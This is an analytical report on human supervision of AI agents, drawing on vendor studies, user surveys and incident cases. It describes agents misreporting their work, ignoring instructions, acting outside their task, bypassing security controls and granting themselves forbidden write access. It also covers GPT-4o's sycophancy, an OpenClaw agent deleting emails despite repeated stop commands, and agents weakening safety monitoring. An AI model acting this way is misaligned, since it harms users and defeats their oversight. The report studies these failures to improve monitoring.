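People who use an agent for their own work have no conflict of interest in supervising it, though they can still be mistaken or tired. They also face many more decisions than a loan officer does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users of Claude Code supervised the agent. At the time, it asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn the prompts off for a whole session and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

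Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them switched the prompts off in about 20% of sessions. At 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

Anthropic suggests that users learn to monitor better. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom need to interrupt, while more experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The other interpretation is habituation, in which users grow tired of the prompts, switch them off, and interrupt more only because they have no other way left to stop the agent.

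The lack of another way to stop the agent when prompts are off probably explains only part of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns. As a rough calculation, suppose that all sessions are equally long and that experience changes only how often users switch the prompts off, not how often they interrupt with or without them. Users would then have to interrupt 21% of turns without prompts and 1% of turns with them to produce the rise. A rate of 21% seems too high. In *SWE-chat*, whose records do not come from the vendor, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent.

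This may have causes other than the users' attention. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The figures also cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day. Such people may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

Caught errors can account for only some of the rise, because users interrupt for a mix of reasons. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% when users changed their requirements partway through. In 14%, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

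Users may also intervene less because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A count of interventions is therefore a poor measure of vigilance without a count of mistakes.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. *SWE-chat* found the reverse, with the agent asking questions in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. The two studies cover different users and may define a question differently, but their disagreement is a reason not to rely on the agent to say when it needs help.

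Interruptions are also a small part of how users monitor agents. In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually by telling the agent what to correct once it had finished. Much of the monitoring apparently happens when users look at the result. That is less worrying for visible mistakes in code, which the user can still undo, than for a deleted database or a message the agent has already sent.

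### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Anthropic's August 2026 report on its decision to replace permission prompts with automated review supports the habituation reading more than the February study did. Users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of habituation by itself. If only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, an attentive user would approve almost all of them, and a 3% rejection rate would look strict. The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence, because they approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they saw.

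The contrast with plans is more informative. A plan contains choices about what the user wants, such as which approach to take or what to leave alone, and she can often judge these better than the agent can. A prompt covers one command, often a technical one, and interrupts other work. So a user may have stopped reading prompts but still read plans carefully. Some rejections of plans may just be requests for changes, so the 39% shows that users engage with plans, but not that they find the errors in them.

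Many users have also stopped some prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed tools such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

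A standing permission can be a sensible way to reduce monitoring, since most people catch little by reading prompts. But it has a wider effect than approving one bad command, because a rule written to avoid prompts about tests may also let the agent delete files months later. When switched on, Anthropic's automated review limits this danger by suspending rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.

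### Harm in flagged sessions

The same report compares harm under manual approval and automated review. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Harm that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those under automated review. The rate was higher under manual approval at every level of severity.

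These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and the difference could matter a great deal. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions under each arrangement.

| | Manual approval | Automated review, flagged equally often | Automated review, flagged three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Share with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Sessions with such harm | 6.3 | 2.4 | 7.2 |

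Automated review would look worse if its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. They might be flagged more often because they tend to run longer and include more actions. But they might be flagged less often if the safety systems and the automated reviewer miss the same kinds of harm, since some of what the reviewer lets through would then never reach the sample.

Users also chose for themselves whether to keep manual approval, and those who kept it may have done different work. The comparison agrees with the tester experiment, which makes the direction of the result more believable, but the size of the difference in everyday use is still uncertain.

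Individual incidents give a better idea of the stakes. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. The reviewer stopped both. A user who approved either command by reflex would have caused a serious loss during a routine task.

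### Data that would separate the two readings

A higher interruption rate can occur with either better or worse monitoring. In an invented example, an agent goes wrong in 50 of 1,000 turns.

| User | Turns interrupted | Interrupted turns that were going wrong | Share of wrong turns stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Experienced, with better aim | 90 | 40 | 80% |
| Experienced, but habituated | 90 | 10 | 20% |

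The vendor's records show the same 9% for both experienced users. Telling them apart requires knowing which turns were going wrong, including those that nobody interrupted. A vendor could have a random sample of turns reviewed by experts who don't know whether the user stepped in, and then calculate the last column for users at different levels of experience.

Prompts are easier to test because vendors already have systems that rate how dangerous a command is. They could compare how often users approve risky and harmless commands. If users approve 97% of both, they are not reading the prompts. If they approve 99% of the harmless commands and 50% of the risky ones, most of the overall 97% approval rate reflects good judgment. Tracking the same users over time would show whether their judgment improves or declines. To learn whether switching off prompts causes harm, a vendor would also have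 to assign the setting at random for a while, as the car parts retailer did with its overrides.

### Knowing the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, measures users' knowledge of their tasks but not their vigilance. A model rated how well each user seemed to know the task. On this measure, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can tell the agent exactly which rules a script must follow and notices when it gets one wrong.

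A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had reached the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures compare sessions of similar type, estimated value, subject and month.

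Experts also supervised fewer steps. An instruction from an expert typically led to 12 actions, and one from a novice led to five. Across all users, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Experts' success with longer stretches of unsupervised work supports the idea that people can monitor less and direct the work better. Familiarity with code made only a modest difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

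Part of this pattern may come from how Anthropic measured it. The model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. When the agent does well for reasons unrelated to the user's expertise, the user has fewer chances to look ignorant. The ratings also concern knowledge of the task, which is different from the understanding of how the agent reaches its decisions that Dowding and Taylor expect to lower agency costs.

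Users can gain experience with an agent without gaining expertise in the task. Someone can run 750 sessions without learning any more about accounting. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, better programmers fixed more hidden faults, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The better-aim reading is therefore more plausible for users who know their task well than for those who have only used the agent a lot.

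### Errors that leave no trace

A task verified as successful can still contain errors. When participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed a hidden fault, a vendor would probably have recorded most of those tasks as successes, because the code passed its tests and the user seemed content.

Software is also easier to check than most work, because a programmer can test code by running it. The invoice firm has no equivalent test for an invoice. Anthropic found that software accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through its programming interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. It expects the shift away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Even so, its records showed some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex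 ones, and it regards these estimates as upper limits.

Outsiders can now check some of the vendors' claims. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines the SWE-chat records with others that developers left in public code repositories, totaling 20,574 sessions across 1,639 projects. Developers who publish their sessions may work more carefully than those who don't, and the data include no confidential company work.

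A firm that uses coding agents could learn more about unnoticed errors from its own records. It could randomly select changes made some months earlier, have an engineer check them for faults, and compare the changes where users had watched the agent closely with those where they had left it alone. If the closely watched code had as many faults, the firm would have been paying for supervision that did not reduce them.

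## What users report about supervising AI agents

Users can describe problems that a vendor's records miss, such as an agent that finished the task but ignored how they wanted it done. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and then questioned 73 experienced users. The researchers looked for cases where an agent didn't behave as the user expected, and excluded those where it wasn't capable of the task.

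### The commonest complaints

The researchers read posts and drew up 23 categories of failure, with a language model suggesting categories they had missed. The model then labeled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Six categories make up two thirds of the failures.

| Failure | Typical case | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | An agent apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times | 15.4% |
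| Ignoring an explicit instruction | Told to fix two errors and touch nothing else, the agent rewrote much of the project | 13.0% |
| Departing from the expected procedure | The user approved a plan and the agent did something else | 11.5% |
| Misreporting its own actions | The agent reported an update to a file that it had not changed | 10.3% |
| Using more resources than the task needed | The agent called a language model 50 times where a simple lookup would have done | 9.1% |
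| Acting outside the task | Told to work in one folder, the agent edited files in others | 7.5% |

These are shares of complaints, which may differ a lot from how often agents fail. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and these communities lean toward programming. The model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

The share of complaints about agents that broke instructions or strayed from plans fell from 31% to 21%. The share about agents that ran too long, wasted resources or stopped too early rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month, or about ten points in all. Because the shares add up to 100%, the fall in the first share would by itself have raised the second by roughly four points. The remaining six or so points look like a real change.

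Mittal and colleagues suggest that models now follow instructions better, so users give them longer tasks, which leave more room for waste. In the drift experiments, newer models kept to their goals much better than older ones, which is consistent with the claim about following instructions. A user with a newer agent may therefore spend less on correcting wrong work and more on work that produces nothing useful.

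### Serious failures are harder to notice

In July and August 2026, each of the 73 users read five short scenarios of different failures. They said whether they had experienced each failure, then rated how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks afterwards. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category of failure.

People tended to rate the categories they considered more serious as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability across the 23 categories). Bypassing a security control had the highest average severity, at 4.2 out of 5, and was less noticeable than average. Taking drastic action without asking, giving too much authority to subordinate agents, and misreporting completed work were also less noticeable than average. Asking for permission needlessly, which no user could overlook, had an average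 severity of only 1.9.

In one scenario, a user told an agent that a folder was read-only. The agent agreed, then gave itself permission to write there and overwrote a file. The user found out only through Git, a program that tracks changes to code.

Users tend to check for the problems they have already seen, which may not be the most expensive ones. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop ten times a year, at a cost of $20 each time, and its user notices nine of the ten. The agent also bypasses a security control twice a year, at an average cost of $1,000 each time, and she notices one in ten. After five years she has noticed 45 loops and one bypass, although the loops have cost her $1,000 in total and the bypasses $10,000.

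The survey's method may have exaggerated the correlation. People who had experienced a failure rated the case they remembered, while the others imagined one and rated it 0.6 to 0.8 points more serious and generally harder to notice. Most ratings of rare failures came from people who had only imagined them, so these failures would look more serious and harder to notice even if they were neither. For example, only one of 14 raters had experienced an information leak, while 15 of 17 had seen an agent give in to a user's mistaken opinion. That difference could add 0.5 to 0.7 points to the severity rating of leaks. Average severity ranged from 1.8 to 4.2, so most of the variation must have another source.

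People who had experienced a failure also rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who only found it plausible. People can only remember failures they noticed, so the remembered cases were bound to be the more visible ones. The difference could also mean that experience teaches users to spot failures, but experience with agents made no detectable difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment on hidden faults.

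### What people forget to mention

Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when they had used an agent and something went wrong. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the study was about, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When participants later read the scenarios, each of the 23 categories matched at least one person's experience. Thirteen of 16 raters had encountered an agent that answered criticism with excessive flattery or apology, but nobody had mentioned this before reading the scenarios. The number of people who recognized a category was unrelated to how often people had recalled it (a correlation of −0.06) or to its rank on Reddit (0.03).

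Mittal and colleagues attribute the missing categories to the limits of memory, but the question probably explains some of them. Users were asked for only one occasion. If 36 people with perfect memories each named one failure, and all 23 kinds were equally common, their answers would still cover only about 18 kinds. People asked what went wrong are also more likely to mention a deleted file than an unwanted apology.

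A firm that asks its staff what has gone wrong with an agent will hear about the most memorable problems. Showing staff a list of possible failures should bring fuller answers, but it may also lead some people to report failures that don't quite match what happened to them. With either method, the firm won't learn about failures that nobody noticed.

### Instructions, permissions and checking

Participants also described how they had responded, or would respond, to each failure. Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common lasting change was to the agent's instructions, which accounted for 36% of the remedies they described. They more often tightened permissions after an agent had overstepped its authority, and checked more by hand after it had misreported its work or gamed a test.

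People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose tighter permissions, while those who had experienced it preferred instructions and checking. Mittal and colleagues call the experienced users more pragmatic. Instructions take seconds to write and don't block useful work. But Zhou and colleagues found that agents often break written rules, so the tighter permissions that inexperienced users proposed may be better for serious failures.

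More experienced users were more willing to delegate again, by about 0.9 points on the five-point scale. Users were most clearly deterred when an agent bypassed a security control, after which their average willingness was only 2.1. The researchers recruited frequent users, so they would have missed anyone who had stopped using agents altogether because of a bad failure.

Two participants' answers show that a severity rating is a poor measure of the work lost to a failure. One discarded all of an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, but rated the failure slightly serious. The other abandoned an overbuilt design and rated the failure not at all serious. Both said they would delegate again.

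Research offers users little help with some of these everyday losses. Eleven of 17 raters had seen an agent keep running without making progress, but Mittal and colleagues found no settled name for the problem and only three papers that proposed remedies, none of them tested on agents working for a user. Across the 23 categories, failures that fewer people had experienced tended to have more mature research fields (a correlation of −0.46). Information leaks, for example, have a mature research field, which Mittal and colleagues think is justified because a rare leak can do great harm.

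### The hours that supervision takes

For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. The survey ran between December 2025 and January 2026. Workers said that automation with AI saved them about 11 hours a week. They also said they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which Hinds and colleagues call "botsitting".

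| Activity | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Supplying context, such as which file is current | 2.3 |
| Supervising the output | 2.2 |
| Debugging mistakes | 1.7 |
| Cleaning up and switching between tools | 0.2 |

Of the four activities, only supervising the output is clearly a monitoring cost. Supplying context is closer to giving instructions, and debugging is corrective action. At the invoice clerk's rate of $40 an hour, supervision costs $88 a week per worker, and all four activities together cost $256.

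The Index comes from the Work AI Institute, which belongs to the software company Glean. In its press release for the Index, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), Glean attributes the lost gains to a lack of context. Glean sells software that gives AI access to a company's own data, so the largest item in the table is also the problem its product is meant to solve. Academics from several universities co-wrote the report, but its figures come from workers' own estimates.

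Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* treats the 11 hours as the saving before subtracting supervision time, and says that more than half of that time "comes back in another form". Subtracting the 6.4 hours of supervision leaves a net saving of 4.6 hours.

The Index doesn't make clear whether workers had already subtracted their time with AI from the 11 hours they reported saving, but its figures suggest they had subtracted some of it. The 6.4 hours of botsitting are 37% of their time with AI, which makes about 17 hours in all. Another 36%, or 6.2 hours, goes to producing work with AI, and the rest to learning the tools and building agents. If workers had subtracted nothing, they would be spending 12.6 hours on producing work and botsitting to save 11, a net loss even before counting the rest of their time with AI. This fits poorly with the 75% who say AI makes them more productive.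 More likely, they subtracted at least the 6.2 hours, and some may have subtracted the botsitting too. The net saving would then be between 4.6 and 11 hours.

Less supervision would not necessarily bring larger gains. Workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported little benefit. They were also more likely to have caught and fixed an AI error in the past month (79% compared with 64%). Workers judged their own performance, so these figures don't prove that the extra supervision helped.

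### How much work goes unchecked

Hinds and colleagues also report that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", which they define as delivering AI work that the worker has not verified, does not fully understand or could not defend. The figure includes anyone who admits to at least one of several practices, so it includes workers who use an unapproved tool but check all of its output. In the survey, 41% sometimes delivered work they could not explain, 38% used unapproved tools, 37% used approved tools in ways that broke the rules, 28% had blamed AI for their own mistakes, and 12% knowingly delivered output they believed was wrong.

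Thirty-nine percent of respondents said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work without fully checking it. Some people probably concealed the habit, so the true share may be higher. But "sometimes" could mean a routine email, for which a full check might be more trouble than the errors it would catch.

The employer bears much of the loss when an employee skips a worthwhile check. In organizations that measured only productivity, 74% of workers admitted to at least one of the listed practices, compared with 64% in those that also measured quality. Organizations that measure quality may differ in other ways, but the result fits Huang and colleagues' model of checking. Among workers who felt worn out by AI, 95% admitted to these practices, compared with 55% of other workers, as the research on approval fatigue would suggest.

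### Two independent surveys

Two American surveys from the summer of 2026 covered time saved but not hours of supervision. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 workers online for Northeastern University. They found that 45% used AI for work at least once a month, 33% saved at least an hour a week with it, and only 9% saved eight hours or more.

Even among those monthly users, only about one in five saved eight hours, so the 11 hours in the Index cannot be typical of American workers who use AI. Part of the difference comes from the samples, since the Index covers full-time computer workers and leans toward technology firms and senior staff. Lazer and colleagues also found that 8% of workers accounted for half of all the hours saved, so a few heavy users can raise the average far above what most workers save.

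Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,106 employed adults. They came from a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits by sampling addresses, which makes the sample more representative than one of online volunteers. Workers said that about one in six of the tasks they did with AI now took longer than before. They reported saving time on 37% of tasks when AI did part of the work and on 53% when it did most or all of it.

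All these savings depend on how long the same task would have taken that week without AI, which workers could not observe. Workers can report more reliably on what they did, such as whether they edited an output. They reported using 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworking or mostly redoing 5%. Workers in the Index, by contrast, said that 36% of their AI sessions failed and needed a restart or substantial rework. Both could be true, because a worker may restart twice and then use the third output almost unchanged.

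The 66% figure is hard to interpret for anyone trying to lower agency costs, because a worker who read an output closely and found nothing wrong would give the same answer as one who passed it on without reading it.

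## Cases in which delegated systems drifted and users tried to correct them

Surveys cover many failures but seldom trace one from its cause to its correction. Well-documented cases do, and they can show that a failure is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. The cases here became public because they cost a lot of money, affected many people or embarrassed someone prominent, whereas drift that users catch early rarely makes the news. Several of the accounts also come from the companies that made the mistakes.

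### A trading system that outran its owners

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how this program went wrong on August 1, 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

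In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The function relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on only seven of the eight servers. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so the eighth server ran the old code and kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete.

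While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's program made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of unwanted short positions, on which it lost more than $460 million.

Starting at 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Nobody acted on this warning, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed that limit in less than a second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it or sound an alarm.

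The staff then tried to find the cause while the program kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. Disconnecting the program first would have stopped the losses whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Ten months earlier, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, far less than the firm lost in the later episode.

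### A home buyer in a changing market

Zillow, a property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell, using software to help forecast their sale prices. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It lost about $304 million on the program that quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for.

The Truth About Mortgage's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down Because It Can't Forecast Future Home Prices* notes that the shutdown was odd in such a strong housing market. Rising prices did not protect Zillow, because a forecast can be too high even when prices go up. Chief executive Rich Barton said in Zillow's announcement (2021) that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

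The resale price is the best test of such a forecast, but it is known only months after the purchase. Zillow was buying about 745 homes a week. If it overpaid by $30,000 on each, every week it failed to notice the error would have cost it about $22 million. Comparing the forecasts each week with the latest sale prices of similar homes could have shortened the delay, though not by much if the market turned suddenly.

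In October, Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy homes, citing a backlog of renovations and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). About two weeks later, it announced that it would close its home-buying business, cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 employees and sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion.

It is hard to tell how much of the loss the software caused. Managers decided how many homes to buy, and ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the program also needed too much capital. If nobody could have forecast prices six months ahead, retraining the software would not have helped, and Zillow had to choose between buying fewer homes and buying none.

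### A chatbot that became too agreeable

Knight and Zillow controlled the systems they relied on, but people who ask ChatGPT for advice use a model that OpenAI can change at any time. In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not actively announce it.

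OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's increased sycophancy to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' immediate reactions helped produce a model that served them worse, much as Dowding and Taylor fear when an algorithm follows what people choose instead of what they would want on reflection.

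The same problem affected the tests before the launch. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and its results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users' feedback was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

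OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24. Early usage and user feedback led it to change the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The correction took five days, which is quick, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the harm the bad advice did them is hard to estimate.

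A user might have got better answers by asking for blunt criticism, but she first had to suspect that the praise was undeserved. Many people would find undeserved praise harder to notice than a wrong price, because a flattering answer gives them no reason to check.

### Worse answers that users noticed first

In August 2025 some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three separate faults. From August 5, some requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made a model overlook the most likely next word.

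The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some of them were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

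Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited how much of the affected conversations engineers could read. The early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, so Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. It corrected the routing on September 4 and finished deploying the fix on its own platforms on September 16. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident page, marked the problem as resolved the next day, six weeks after the first fault.

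An individual customer could hardly have done better. If she had run 50 test questions in separate sessions in mid-August, when 0.8% of requests went to a wrong server, she would have had about a one in three chance of reaching one at all, and she might still have received a good answer. In the worst hour she would almost certainly have reached one, but by then Anthropic was already investigating.

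An attempted correction exposed one of the faults. Engineers had found a related error in December 2024 and added a temporary workaround. They removed it in August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding a more serious fault.

### A setting that most users left alone

Claude Code's quality declined again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes, all in the software around the model.

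| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Scores fell 3% on one test |

Users could reverse the first change. Anthropic told them about the change in a message inside the program and later made the setting more visible, but most kept the lower default. Some may have preferred faster answers. Others did not know about the change, including one programmer who wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had lost perhaps a day of work because of it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Claude Code users could change the setting, but people with the Pro versions of Cowork or the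 Claude desktop program could not.

TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* describes how one customer measured the decline. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed records of more than 6,800 coding sessions. She used a small program to count the times the agent gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. She also found that the agent had begun to edit files before reading enough of the surrounding code.

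Her records were good evidence that the agent had got worse but weaker evidence of why. She connected the decline to an update that had hidden the model's written reasoning, and argued that the model was reasoning less. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the update changed only what users saw, and that the missing reasoning in her records had probably distorted her analysis. He agreed that two other changes, including the lower default, had affected how long the model reasoned.

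Hiding the reasoning also made it harder for some users to correct the agent. In the same discussion, one user described reading the reasoning to stop the agent when it was heading in the wrong direction, and another used it to notice instructions they had forgotten to give. Others objected that the written reasoning may be misleading, but even then it can reveal a missing instruction. Cherny pointed out that users could turn on summaries of the reasoning.

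Many customers also suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power by giving them worse service. The company denied this and said it had lowered the default because users complained of long waits and high usage. But shorter reasoning also saves computing power, so users could not tell from the results why the company had made the change. This is the double agent problem that Dowding and Taylor describe.

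### An email agent that kept deleting

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on her own computer. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her permission. It began deleting them anyway. She had a way to stop it but could not use it from where she was. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots of the exchange.

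At 6:00 p.m. the Meta executive asked the agent what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", but it continued. She wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb". According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she ended the agent's processes there, and it later reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. People can usually recover trashed email for a while, so the lasting damage may have been small.

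Yue said her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary left out her instruction. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes how this process keeps recent messages intact and summarizes older ones. An instruction given at the start of a long task is therefore among the first things at risk. The email agent that Wang and colleagues tested failed in the same way.

The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, but this was little evidence of how it would handle the real one, because the test inbox was never large enough to trigger compaction. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she called it a "rookie mistake".

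Her attempts to stop it failed for a simpler reason. *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that commenters told her OpenClaw would have obeyed the single word "stop". OpenClaw apparently did not treat her longer messages as that command and passed them to the model as ordinary text. Release notes for an OpenClaw version that appeared within days list new stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which she had typed.

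### What would have helped

The table compares the cases by whether the user could have prevented or shortened the failure. Its middle columns are judgments, because nobody can rerun the events.

| Case | Time to correct | Would understanding have helped? | Would routine monitoring have been faster? | Who held the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Yes, if staff had it beforehand | Yes, if automatic | Knight |
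| Zillow | Unclear, probably months | Little | Perhaps by some weeks | Zillow |
| GPT-4o | 5 days | Somewhat | Yes, with a test for sycophancy | OpenAI |
| Claude, 2025 | 6 weeks | No | Only on the vendor's scale | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Nearly 7 weeks | Yes, for the default setting | Yes, for users with old records | Partly the user |
| Yue's email agent | Minutes | Yes | No | Yue, at her computer |

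The most useful knowledge in these cases was about ordinary software, not the model's reasoning. Yue needed to know that her agent summarized long histories, Knight's staff that old code remained on a server, and Claude Code's users that a default had changed. Someone could have told them each of these facts in a sentence. The cases give some support to Dowding and Taylor's claim that understanding lowers agency costs, but they involve missing knowledge, which is much easier to remedy than a model too complex for anyone to follow.

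Knowing the cause mattered even more for choosing a correction. Knight's staff could see the unwanted positions without knowing about Power Peg, but they misjudged the cause and so spread the fault to seven more servers.

Monitoring failed more often because people did not act on warnings than because there were none. Knight had 97 emails, OpenAI had uneasy testers, and Anthropic had complaints from early August. Another warning might not have prompted action either. An automatic block at Knight's $2 million limit would not have depended on anyone reading a warning, and since the GPT-4o episode OpenAI has committed to blocking launches over doubts about a model's behavior even when its measurements look good. Users also cannot assume that monitoring will stay intact, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

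Yue's agent deleted emails too quickly for weekly samples to help. A rehearsal on a full-sized copy of her inbox would probably have exposed the problem, and permission to read emails but not delete them would have prevented it, even if she had never heard of compaction. She had asked only for suggestions, so the agent didn't need permission to delete anything until she approved them.

Laurenzo's method works for detecting drift over weeks, but it needs records from before the decline. By her account, Claude Code deleted session logs after 20 days unless users changed a setting. A user who kept the default and became suspicious in April would have had no logs from February to compare.

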